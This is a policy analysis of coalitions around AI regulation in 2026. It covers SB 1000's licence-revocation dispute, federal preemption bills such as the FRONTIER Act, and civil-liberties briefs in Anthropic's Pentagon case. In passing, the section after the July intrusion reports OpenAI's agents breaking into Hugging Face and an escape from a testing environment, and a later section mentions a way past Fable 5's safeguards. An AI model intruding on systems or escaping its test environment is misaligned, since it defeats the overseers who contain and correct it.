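Senator Josh Becker's SB 1000 rewrote much of this. The version that the companies objected to made three changes that matter for open models:

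- It removed the threshold of a million users, so the Act would cover anyone who produced a generative AI system that the public could use in California.
- It cut the time for ending a non-compliant licensee's rights from 96 hours to 72.
- It limited that duty to licensees the provider could identify, and said that providers need not monitor what licensees do.

The committee described the new licensing language as a way to fit common practices. The Senate had already passed the bill 33 to 1, and in mid-June the committee had no opposition on file. The companies made their position public about ten days later, so anyone who relied on the official list of supporters and opponents would have missed the dispute.

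### The companies' objection

Open-source licences are designed to be perpetual and irrevocable, as GitHub explained when it joined the coalition. Developers can build on someone else's code because they know the author can't later withdraw permission. If the law requires the author to withdraw it, the author cannot both obey the law and honour the licence.

The coalition asked legislators to amend the bill rather than reject it. It argued that the revocation duty was unnecessary because developers who modify and deploy a system must already obey the Act. It preferred the approach in the EU's code of practice on AI transparency, which lets open-source developers meet this duty by describing best practices in their documentation.

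The revocation duty was already in the 2024 Act, but SB 1000 would have extended it from a few very large providers to everyone who publishes an image generator, including people who work on one in their spare time.

### Whether the systems are free software

Bradley Kühn replied for the Conservancy on 3 July in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature* (Kühn, 2026), calling the coalition's argument "sophistry". He says that none of the generative AI systems in wide public use comes close to being free software, and that users get a thin proprietary interface to secret software on a company's server. He adds that GitHub named no system whose distribution the existing Act had prevented.

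That challenge was unfair, because the Act did not take effect until 2 August, a month after he wrote. His description of the systems is accurate for a hosted service such as GitHub's Copilot, but the clause is about licensees who modify a system, and the people best placed to do that have downloaded the weights. Many popular open models carry open-source licences. A developer's promise not to revoke such a licence for an image model is just as binding whether or not the rest of the system is free software.

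Software Freedom Conservancy's *California AI Transparency Act amendment under consideration in SB 1000*, a template letter for supporters to send to Becker, makes the more careful claim that none of the companies releases an "end-to-end" generative AI system under an open-source licence. This may well be true, but there could still be a conflict over the licence on the weights alone.

There is an older dispute over whether a model with published weights counts as open source. The Free Software Foundation (FSF) wants the training data to be free, which the Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition does not require. The dispute is unresolved, and the G7's labels of May 2026 fall between the two positions. Kühn's test is broader and covers the whole product, including the interface and the server. A model released as bare weights under an open-source licence fails all of these tests. The bill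 could therefore conflict with open-source licences, as the coalition says, even if Kühn is right that the models are not open source.

### Whether a permissive licence can carry the extra term

Permissive licences, such as the MIT licence, let people do almost anything with the software, including passing it on under stricter terms. Kühn agrees that these licences are irrevocable, but points out that a company could release a system under the MIT licence and add a term that satisfies the California law.

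This shows that a company could comply, but not that the result would still be free software. SB 1000 would have required providers to include licence terms requiring the system to keep complying with the Act and allowing the provider to end the rights of a licensee who changes it so that it no longer complies. The GNU Project does not accept licences that make obeying a law a condition, so by its standard Kühn's modified MIT licence would be nonfree. The Conservancy also defends free software, so even free-software advocates do not all agree.

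The extra term also comes too late for models that are already public. People who downloaded a model under the plain MIT licence keep the rights they received and can pass copies on. A developer could add the term to its next release but couldn't enforce it against somebody who had modified the previous one.

### What the GPL provides for

The GNU General Public License (GPL) is the best-known copyleft licence, a type that requires anyone who passes on a modified version to give others the same freedoms. Kühn doubts that any of these companies would release a model under the GPL, but argues that doing so would cause no difficulty. Section 12 of the GPL's third version covers legal duties that conflict with the licence. In the licence's own example, someone who has agreed to collect a royalty on every copy must stop distributing the program altogether, because the GPL doesn't allow that.

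Kühn applies this rule to a company that releases a model under the GPL and then fails to meet the Act's disclosure requirements. The company and everyone who received the model from it would have to stop distributing the model. He also notes that the GPL ends automatically for anyone who violates it, so it has always been irrevocable only for those who comply with it.

The coalition worried about a different case, in which the company complies but one of its licensees removes the disclosures. That licensee has not violated the GPL, which lets people change the program however they like, so the automatic termination would not apply. The company would have to end rights that the licence gives it no grounds to end. Section 12 resolves the contradiction only by stopping the company from distributing the model. A lawyer might call that compatible, but it amounts to a ban for a volunteer project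 that wants to publish an image generator.

Kühn says that if a court rejected his analysis, a simple addition to the GPL's section on additional terms would solve the problem. The FSF, which publishes the GPL, might not want to add a clause that ends users' rights if they remove a label, because in April 2026 it condemned licences that restrict harmful uses.

The coalition therefore had the better argument about the clause as it stood in July. Kühn shows that the conflict would rarely arise among today's big commercial services, but not that open-source licences could accommodate the clause.

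### Small projects and hosting sites

The most serious practical objection to SB 1000 is that, without the user threshold, somebody who adapts an image model at home and puts it online may become a provider with all of the Act's duties. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, according to the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026). The bill reduces the burden by letting providers send users to another organisation's detection tool instead of building one. GitHub's statement doesn't mention this objection, which has little to do with revocation.

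The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) also bars sites that offer model weights or source code for download from knowingly making available, from 1 January 2027, any system that fails to add the required disclosures. When the Act covered only the largest providers, hosts had few models to worry about. Now that it covers everyone, the rule could extend to many of the models on Hugging Face. The word "knowingly" protects hosts that are unaware of a problem, but cautious hosts may still remove small projects or demand paperwork from them. GitHub and Hugging Face run such sites, which gives them a commercial reason to want the Act narrowed.

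It is also unclear what the Act requires of an open-weight developer. The disclosure has to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, but anyone with the weights and code can try to disable the step that adds it. Developers have the same difficulty with tamper-resistant safeguards against misuse. The duty applies only "to the extent technically feasible", which might excuse open-weight developers from most of it. Hobbyists, unlike large companies, probably can't afford a lawyer to find out whether it does.

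### WITNESS takes the Conservancy's side

WITNESS (2026), a human-rights group that helps people record and preserve video evidence of abuses, wrote to Becker on 17 August, asking legislators to keep the termination clause as drafted. It said that it deeply values open source and found the Conservancy's analysis persuasive.

In WITNESS's experience, information about a video's origin usually disappears after the video is made, when a licensee strips out the disclosure or another service reprocesses the file. If some AI-generated videos are marked and others are not, viewers learn that the marks mean nothing. WITNESS called license termination the "only tool available" to stop a licensee who removes the disclosures.

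That is probably too strong. SB 1000 extended the Act to anyone who produces a publicly accessible system, so a licensee who modifies a model and offers it to the public may well have to comply in their own right, as the coalition argued. Kühn said that no widely used system is free software, but WITNESS went further and said that no system the bill would cover is open source. Because the bill has no user threshold, one small open-source image generator would disprove that.

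Other rights groups focused on different parts of the bill. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected to removing the option of a visible label, which it considered the easiest kind for consumers to use. Disability Rights California worried about people who speak through an AI-generated voice because of conditions such as ALS. Labelling their speech as synthetic would misdescribe it and might reveal a disability.

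### How it ended

SB 1000 became law on 30 September 2026 and took effect immediately. The final text no longer requires a provider to end a licence. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a provider that knows a licensee is not complying has 72 hours to either terminate the licensee's rights or send a notice. A licensee who gets a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and must report back.

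| | 2024 Act | SB 1000 in July 2026 | SB 1000 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a provider | Producers of systems with over a million monthly users | Producers of any system open to the public in California | As in July |
| What the provider does about a non-compliant licensee | Revokes the licence within 96 hours | Terminates the licensee's rights within 72 hours | Terminates or sends a notice within 72 hours |
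| What the licensee does | Stops using the system after revocation | Stops using it after termination | After a notice, fixes the system or stops using it within 96 hours, and reports back |
| If the licensee ignores the notice | – | – | The provider tells the state Attorney General |

The coalition got a way to comply without revoking a licence, but not the lighter EU approach it had asked for. WITNESS wanted to keep mandatory termination and lost it, though a licensee who removes the disclosures still faces consequences. SB 1000 now exempts assistive technology until 2029 and no longer includes the visible label. It also drops the user threshold, so the problems for small projects and hosting sites remain.

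The coalition may not have caused the change. TechNet, a technology industry group, had already complained in June that the bill made model developers police their licensees.

The final version also fits the free-software rules better than the one Kühn defended. Providers now have to tell licensees about their legal duties, rather than write those duties into the licence as the July text required. The obligation to fix the system or stop using it comes from the statute, an arrangement the GNU Project accepts for export law.

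### What the Conservancy's support is evidence of

Kühn says he likes the Act because he wants AI companies to be transparent and users to be able to check what a system has produced, and because he thinks it is good for people's right to repair their software. Neither his article nor the template letter mentions pathogens, cyberattacks or loss of control. The Conservancy's support for SB 1000 is good evidence of its view on disclosure rules but doesn't show what it thinks about catastrophic risk, and the same is true of WITNESS.

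The companies' objection is equally weak evidence of how they view that risk. Mozilla and Hugging Face had also objected to SB 1047 (Mozilla, 2024), but a company can oppose both bills because of their effect on published models, whatever it thinks of the risk.

A safety advocate could reasonably approach the Conservancy about a bill that gives users more information about AI systems, but would be mistaken to expect the same support for a rule that limits who may run or modify a model. The Conservancy's arguments would be a poor answer to companies that say a safety bill conflicts with their licences, because those arguments did not fully work here. Copying the enacted version of SB 1000 would be safer, which puts the duty on whoever modifies the model and requires the original developer only to pass on a notice and report anyone who ignores it.

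## Progressive rights groups

Two of the groups that objected to parts of SB 1000, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy and Disability Rights California, also signed a letter in June 2026 opposing the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a federal draft that would have overridden many state AI laws. According to the letter, the draft's sponsors had admitted that these included California's transparency and provenance laws.

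Progressive rights groups approach AI through their concerns about equality, consumer protection and corporate accountability. They want more regulation of AI companies than most open-source foundations do, so they can look like natural partners for safety advocates. But the laws they care about most deal with discrimination, child safety and fraud, and a federal safety bill may put those laws at risk.

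### What the draft would have done

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page draft on 4 June, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. It covered everything from school lessons on AI to labour statistics. These provisions dealt with catastrophic risk:

- Frontier developers would publish their safety procedures and the test results for each model, and report serious incidents.
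- Independent auditors would regularly judge whether each developer's precautions were adequate.
- CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, would license the auditors and write detailed rules, with $100 million a year to do so.

In exchange, states would lose the power for three years to enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called this proposal the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but advised Congress not to pass it as written. Bullock, who writes for the Institute for Law & AI and calls himself "an AI safety guy", thinks federal rules could do things state laws can't. Illinois, for example, requires audits but lets developers choose and pay their own auditors. Strict auditors may therefore lose customers to lenient ones, and Illinois lacks the staff and the explicit authority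 to write rules against this. Under the proposal, CAISI would have the authority and a duty to address conflicts of interest.

He also found it unclear what would happen if an auditor judged a developer's precautions inadequate. He noted that the draft protected whistleblowers only if they reported a violation of federal law, although a dangerous project may be legal.

The dispute over preemption was about the difference between developing a model and deploying it. Supporters of the draft pointed out that states could still regulate deployment. The groups that signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026) replied that the two can't be separated in practice. They argued that if a state forbids a model to help with a bioweapon, produce child sexual abuse material or deny loans by race, the developer can comply only by changing how it trains the model. A company could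 therefore challenge almost any AI law as a rule about development.

That overstates the technical point, because a company can also filter a model's outputs or monitor its users after release. The signers' legal worry is stronger. They expected companies to sue regardless of what the statute meant, and state attorneys general with small budgets to give up. Bullock considers "specifically regulating" a relatively narrow phrase, but no earlier preemption law uses it, so nobody could predict with confidence how courts would read it.

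### Who opposed it

Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, had already organised similar opposition in May 2025, when it gathered more than 140 organisations against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The signers admitted that they would disagree about other parts of the same package but were "united" on this one (Demand Progress, 2025). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. When supporters of preemption tried to add it to a defence bill that autumn, more than 250 groups signed Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025), and Congress left it out.

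The June 2026 letter had over 130 signers, including unions, musicians, parents' groups and environmental organisations. The list also includes the Minnesota House of Representatives and the Minnesota State Senate, presumably because individual legislators signed and were listed by workplace. The total shows how widely people disliked preemption, but not how many organisations would work on an AI safety bill.

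The Alliance for Secure AI is the clearest example of a safety organisation among the signers. It credited the sponsors with taking the issue seriously but wanted states to keep leading on AI protections. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which also campaigns for AI safeguards, didn't sign but opposed the draft separately. Its president, Brad Carson, called restricting the states "a generational mistake", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

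Encode, a youth-led AI safety group, was also absent from the letter, though it had helped lead a coalition of child-safety groups against the 2025 moratorium, according to Common Sense Media.

### The narrower bill

Obernolte and Trahan took the frontier-model provisions out of the draft, rewrote them and introduced them on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the new clause would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in only three areas: transparency about risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their laws on children, on companies that deploy AI and on their own purchasing.

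The June draft threatened laws on present harms, so unions and civil-rights groups got involved. The FRONTIER Act would leave those laws mostly in place but stop states from adding to the rules that safety advocates care about. Safety advocates now had the most to lose, and a rights group could accept the bill with little harm to its own work.

At least one group, Public Knowledge, which works on technology policy and consumer rights, opposed the June draft but endorsed the FRONTIER Act. In an announcement carried by Capitol Releases, Trahan's office attributed the change to the narrower preemption. Trahan wanted to show growing support, but the explanation fits the objection Public Knowledge had made in June.

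The safety organisations also became more favourable to the bill, although it still overrode state rules in their own field. In a release from Trahan's office, Nathan Calvin of Encode called it "meaningfully better" than the draft. ARI accepted that it was an improvement but demanded further work in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). Bullock had predicted that most of the safety community would support the bill or become neutral if it replaced state rules on catastrophic risk with equivalent federal ones and changed nothing else.

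An equivalent federal disclosure law might satisfy Bullock, but it wouldn't meet the conditions the June signers had set. They wanted Congress to leave state laws alone until it offered "far stronger protections" in every area it would override, and they preferred federal minimum standards that states could exceed. They also complained that the draft would not require any company to make its product safe or keep a dangerous one off the market.

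The House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced and had taken no further action by early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In November the Democrats won majorities in both chambers. On the 19th Trahan published an outline of a revised version with "floor preemption", which would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes. Her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

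Trahan had still not released the full text by the end of November, so it was unclear how the floor would apply to a state law that required fewer disclosures than Congress did but imposed much larger fines. Someone would have to decide whether such a law was more protective. If companies could take each of these questions to court, the June signers' fear of expensive lawsuits would apply to the new version too.

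The groups cooperated repeatedly against a common enemy for a little over a year, from the moratorium to the June draft. They shared a single demand, and began to judge the bill separately once its sponsors partly met it. Trahan's floor is close to what the June signers asked for, so it could bring them and the safety organisations together again. Cooperating would be harder than it was on the letters, because they would have to agree on what the federal law requires as well as on what it leaves alone.

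### What eight groups think of catastrophic risk

The June letter is also the best recent evidence of how several of these groups see AI risk. The signers first mention sexualised chatbots and deepfakes, then AI "sharpening the tools for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and for chemical and biological weapons". They cite OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks for the latter, but don't mention loss of control.

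The table covers eight groups that a safety advocate is likely to meet. A dash means that the question is open.

| Group | Latest evidence | Catastrophic misuse | Loss of control | What it wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) | Official filing, March 2024 | Thought broad rules on open models would rest on "speculative risks" | – | Research before restrictions on open models |
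| Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) | Panel, December 2026 | – | – | Federal law that matches the strongest state protections |
| Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) | Joint letter, June 2026 | Accepts it | – | A federal floor |
| Demand Progress | The same letter, which it organised | Accepts it | – | A federal floor |
| Tech Oversight Project | The same letter; requests to Democrats, November 2026 | Accepts it | – | Hearings with technology executives; laws on social media, AI and data centres |
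| AI Now Institute | Joint letter, June 2026 | Accepts it | – | A federal floor |
| Access Now | Joint letter, June 2026 | Accepts it | – | A federal floor |
| European Digital Rights | – | – | – | – |

The table's "Accepts it" entry for Demand Progress rests on one sentence in a joint letter about something else, so it is less certain than the table suggests. A group that cared only about state power could have signed without objecting to that sentence. In *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026), which announced the letter, Demand Progress spokesman Colin McGlynn talks about children, suicide, pornographic deepfakes and the use of AI in decisions on health, jobs and the military, but not about weapons. The group evidently finds the larger risks credible enough to put in a letter to Congress, but it campaigns on the present ones.

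CAIDP's signature is consistent with its earlier positions. In March 2023 it asked the Federal Trade Commission to halt further commercial releases of GPT-4, citing bias, deception and risks to public safety. Its president, Marc Rotenberg, also signed that month's open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

EPIC is harder to place. It signed the 2025 letter against the moratorium, and EPIC (2025) quotes a passage that mentions discrimination alongside the "unpredictable safety risks" of a young industry. That phrase could cover anything from a faulty chatbot to a pandemic. When Colorado replaced its AI law in May 2026, EPIC complained that the new version removed important testing requirements, so it does value testing. Its executive director, Alan Butler, has mostly argued about who has the legal power to override the states. *Panelists Debate Federal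 Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he said in December that Congress should identify the strongest state protections and match them. EPIC might therefore be interested in a federal testing law modelled on the toughest state law, whatever its views on pathogen risks.

European Digital Rights, a network of European organisations, had no obvious reason to sign a letter about American state law. Its campaign over the EU's AI Act focused on biometric surveillance and the rights of people affected by AI systems, so its view of catastrophic risk is unclear from that work.

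### The distraction argument

Many people in this part of the digital-rights community have argued that talk of catastrophe is a distraction. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors made the case in a widely read reply to the pause letter of March 2023. They wrote that its concern with hypothetical future systems ignored harms that AI companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. The argument usually runs as follows:

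1. Attention is scarce. Legislators, reporters and funders who spend their time on extinction have less for discrimination or fraud.
2. Talk of extinction serves the AI companies. It makes their products sound powerful and their engineers sound like the only people qualified to advise on regulation.
3. People whom AI harms today therefore lose protection.

The conclusion also depends on the often unstated assumption that attention to extinction takes attention away from present harms. It could instead take attention away from unrelated topics, such as tax policy or sports.

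Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, they showed some participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat and others headlines about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic threats made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation. Participants remained more concerned about immediate harms than distant ones.

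This is good evidence against crowding out in public opinion, at least shortly after somebody reads a headline. It is much weaker evidence about institutions such as legislative committees, which have limited time for hearings. Lau and colleagues describe incoming Democratic chairs with plans to investigate AI companies, data centres, surveillance and Nvidia. Some of those chairs reportedly lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees. Nvidia's board had reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive by 23 November, after President Trump lobbied its directors, and Huang was due to testify in early December. In this case, an espionage scandal competes for committee time more obviously than extinction risk does.

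The second premise is partly true. A company can gain from seeming to hold a dangerous technology that only it understands, and strict rules may cost its smaller rivals more. But a company's motive for a warning doesn't make the warning false. The June signers seem to agree, since they used the companies' own safety frameworks as evidence that the weapons risk is real. It's also hard to see every warning as marketing after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the whole industry to slow down, though a slowdown might still suit a company that is ahead.

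Preemption supports the third premise better than attention does. The June draft would have set federal rules on catastrophic risk in exchange for preempting state laws. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft "trades away existing and future child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). Present victims could have lost protection this way even if everyone had paid them full attention. But concern about catastrophe didn't require the trade, because within seven weeks the sponsors had written a version that left most of those laws in place.

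Safety advocates can also reply that the two kinds of harm sometimes need the same remedy. The June signers' own examples, a bioweapon and a racist loan decision, both depend on how a developer trains and tests its model. But software that screens loan applicants is often far too simple to count as a frontier model, and audits of OpenAI or Anthropic would not cover it. A rights group that wants help with loan software therefore gains little from a partner whose bill covers only frontier models.

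CDT's 2024 filing came closer to the distraction argument than the June letter did. CDT warned that if the government regulated open models broadly on the basis of speculative risks, "critical safety issues may be left under-addressed". However, CDT was objecting to one kind of regulation, and it asked for more rigorous research into the risks.

### After the July intrusion

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and more incidents and warnings followed in August and September. Politicians reacted quickly. In the sponsors' announcement of the FRONTIER Act, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Erin Houchin cited that week's escape from a testing environment. The same day, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security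 order dangerous systems shut down. According to *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026), the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the intrusion that preceded it.

Some progressives went much further. On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on AI that could exceed human cognitive abilities, and an immediate pause on advanced development until a new agency had safeguards in place. An opinion article in Common Dreams, a progressive outlet, treated loss of control as a serious danger and reported a warning from Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, of "existential risks to every aspect of our lives". Türk wanted governments to base their response on international human rights law. Rights groups that dislike the language of AI safety may find his language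 easier to adopt.

It is much less clear that the incidents changed the position of any of the eight groups. The five that signed the June letter had acknowledged the risk of cyberattacks and weapons a month before the intrusion, so the intrusion can't explain their position. EPIC's comments of 31 July were about the Federal Trade Commission's authority over state law, and Butler made a similar argument about Congress in December. In November the Tech Oversight Project asked Democrats for hearings and legislation on AI, social media and data centres, which fits its existing agenda.

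The Alliance for Secure AI sounded more hopeful in August, when Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) set out the group's view that lawmakers were "no longer debating AI governance in the abstract". But the FRONTIER Act and OpenAI's admission had come in the same week, and either could explain the change in tone.

Advocates could put the question to the groups directly by asking whether loss of control now belongs in their next letter to Congress.

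### Open models and concentrated power

These groups also disagree about open models, mostly because they disagree about what would weaken the large AI companies.

In March 2024 the US Commerce Department was considering whether to restrict open weights. CDT (2024) told it that open models spread power that would otherwise collect in a few closed companies. The cost of chips already pushes the market towards concentration. If many employers or lenders relied on the same closed system, one error could lead them all to reject the same person. A handful of companies would also decide what knowledge and expression their models allowed. Businesses that build on these models complained to CDT in interviews that closed providers kept changing the models and the terms of service.

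CDT conceded that openness does not solve the problem of monopoly, since Google had used its open-source browser and phone operating system to increase its own power. The concern about everyone using the same system also applies to open models. Most developers build on the same few, so a flaw in a popular one could exclude the same people in many places.

David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker took a much more sceptical view in *Open (for Business)* (2023). West helps to run the AI Now Institute, and Whittaker co-founded it. They argued that publishing a model does little to democratise AI while a few companies control the computing power, the data and the development tools, and that those companies can use the language of openness to resist regulation. CDT cited the paper as evidence of concentration in the closed market and agreed about the problem, but had more faith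 in open models as part of the remedy.

Their scepticism that open models reduce the big companies' power isn't an argument for keeping weights private. Someone who shares it may want competition law or public computing power, and may fear that a licensing scheme for weights would entrench the same companies. Safety advocates therefore can't tell from this paper alone whether AI Now supports release restrictions.

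The June letter doesn't discuss open models, so it doesn't show where AI Now or the other signers stand on them today. But one footnote, which cites the study *Deepfakes on Demand*, suggests how some of them might come to support restrictions. *Deepfakes on Demand* found that 96% of the deepfake models it examined, which are modified image generators that anyone can download, target women. For a group that campaigns against sexual deepfakes, the inability to recall published weights is already a practical problem with identifiable victims. Such a group might support limits on hosting these models, which would affect Hugging Face and hobbyists long before they affected a frontier developer.

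CDT's defence is also more than two years old and predates open models that can turn a published security fix into a working attack. In 2024, CDT asked for better evidence of what open models add to existing risks. An advocate could now send it that evidence and ask whether its position has changed.

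## Civil-liberties and free-market groups

In 2026, CDT also joined the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in filing a court brief in support of Anthropic, which the Pentagon had blacklisted after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. EFF took Anthropic's side too, as did the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Most of these groups defended Anthropic for reasons that have little to do with the catastrophic risks it often warns about, so their support does not necessarily make them allies of safety advocates.

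These groups mainly want to limit what governments can do, whereas the progressive groups focus mostly on limiting companies. The R Street Institute and TechFreedom, two free-market think tanks in Washington, also belong in this category.

### Two kinds of distrust

People often treat two different reasons for opposing AI rules as one. The first is distrust of state power over speech and code, since officials may decide what programmers can publish or what a model can output, and may use AI to watch citizens. The second is distrust of economic regulation, on the grounds that it raises costs, slows new products and protects the companies that can afford lawyers.

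Two hypothetical cases show the difference between free-market and free-speech concerns. A law requiring frontier developers to protect their weights with an expensive security system would cost them money without regulating speech, so someone who cared only about speech could accept it. If an official quietly asked a developer to make its model stop criticising the president, complying would cost almost nothing, but a free-speech group would probably sue.

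Cato relies on both reasons. In *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression*, Inserra (2024) describes two ways regulation limits what people can say with AI. Costly rules keep new companies out, so users have fewer models with different views to choose from. Governments also press developers to suppress particular content, such as what officials consider misinformation or hate speech. The argument about new companies uses an economic premise to reach a conclusion about free speech, which helps explain why people confuse the two kinds of distrust.

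Inserra calls the fear of AI a "moral panic", but he thinks that companies should stop their models from producing malware or instructions for bioweapons, and that autonomous military technology justifies extreme caution. He objects mainly to the government taking charge. He criticised a Senate proposal to require licences and audits, but was less critical of a bill that would have the government support technical standards. His paper dates from July 2024, long before Mythos, so an advocate should ask whether Cato still sees the risks that way.

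FIRE is easier to classify. Inserra quotes its president, Greg Lukianoff, who told Congress that "regulatory overreach" was the most chilling threat the government posed in this field. Lukianoff worried that overreach would limit what AI can add to human knowledge. He didn't mention the cost to companies, although his objection sounds like a free-market complaint.

The R Street Institute's published argument is mostly economic. Its article *Regulators are misguided in efforts to restrict open-source AI*, which followed the Commerce Department's July 2024 report, warns that arbitrary limits on open models would reduce innovation, competition and transparency. The article claims that "there is nothing dangerous about transparency". That slogan leaves out the main difficulty with open weights, which is that people can use and alter a model as well as inspect it. The article also quotes the department's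 conclusion that restrictions might become appropriate later, so R Street has at least acknowledged that new evidence could matter.

The ACLU and EFF have based their recent positions on concerns about speech and privacy rather than a general dislike of regulation. Both want Congress to pass more laws against government surveillance.

### The Pentagon's blacklist

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes". The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, argued that a supplier's policy preferences could leave soldiers with ineffective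 weapons.

On 27 February 2026, in social media posts, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk". The designation barred military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Gold and Cole (2026) report in *Judge blocks Pentagon's effort to 'punish' Anthropic* that the government had previously used the label only for companies it connected with foreign adversaries.

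Hegseth used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts: a federal district court in California and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the California court issued a preliminary injunction against the measures in her case. She called them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", because the Pentagon had complained in its records of Anthropic's hostility in the press.

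### What the briefs argued

Outside groups filed briefs on several different grounds:

- FIRE, EFF, Cato, the industry group Chamber of Progress and the First Amendment Lawyers Association filed jointly. They argued that the government was punishing Anthropic for protected speech.
- The ACLU and CDT wrote about surveillance and the value of Anthropic's campaign against it.
- The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation combined free speech with a defence of the free market. BCLP, the law firm that drafted its brief, says the foundation also worried that Anthropic would lose the scale it needs against global competitors.
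- The Foundation for American Innovation thought Congress had set conditions that the Pentagon had not met. In Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), its lawyers say the power to deal with supply-chain risks "deserves serious respect".

The five groups in the joint brief filed FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026) in the California court in March. In FIRE's brief of 17 June, they asked Lin for a final judgment. Anthropic (2026) also lists them among its supporters in the D.C. Circuit.

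The Cato Institute's *Anthropic v. Department of War* explains the groups' legal theory, which matters for safety rules. They see Anthropic's choices about how Claude behaves as editorial decisions, like a newspaper's, and on that view the Pentagon could not punish the company for refusing to change them. EFF objected more simply that the government was trying to make a private company rewrite its code to serve the government's ends.

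If courts fully accepted that theory, it would also protect a company that wanted fewer guardrails. A developer could use much the same argument to challenge a law requiring every model to refuse questions about pathogens, because the law would dictate how models must answer. A duty to protect weights from theft, or to run tests before release, would be less vulnerable to this challenge because it doesn't prescribe what the model says. Lin did not go as far as the joint brief. EFF's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) acknowledges that her final ruling left open whether a company's limits on the use of its technology are themselves protected speech.

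The ACLU came closer to endorsing Anthropic's position. In an ACLU statement, Patrick Toomey of its National Security Project called the company's advocacy for guardrails "laudable", but those guardrails would stop the government from spying on citizens and using fully autonomous weapons. The ACLU and CDT explained how AI tools can pull sensitive data together, discourage people from speaking and make discriminatory profiling easier. These concerns don't depend on believing that a model will ever help someone cause mass casualties.

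At least one brief defended the limits on technical grounds. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* quotes supporters who argued that today's best AI systems can't safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting. This argument bears on safety more directly than the free-speech argument does.

### The ban on foreign users

In June the administration intervened against Anthropic again. After Amazon reported a way past the safeguards on Fable 5, the public version of Mythos, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. Gold (2026) explains in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the ban covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees.

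Anthropic called the techniques Amazon had found "simple" and said other public models had similar weaknesses. The department first let selected organisations use Mythos, then lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable on 30 June. *US Govt Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Mythos 5, Fable 5* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had promised to look for security risks in Fable and deal with them.

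The episode gave people who distrust the state another argument for open weights. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, had made that argument in the week of the Pentagon's designation. In Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, he told Nathan Lambert that other countries already feared an American president might switch off the closed models their public services use, and he called open weights an "insurance policy" against this. Three months later the government did make a company cut off its foreign customers, though only for a few weeks.

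Ball accepts that advanced AI raises legitimate national security issues, and he thinks a world in which models become cheap commodities would be bleak. His argument is still awkward for safety advocates. They prefer closed models partly because someone can shut them down, and Ball worries about who will have that power.

### Two courts, two answers

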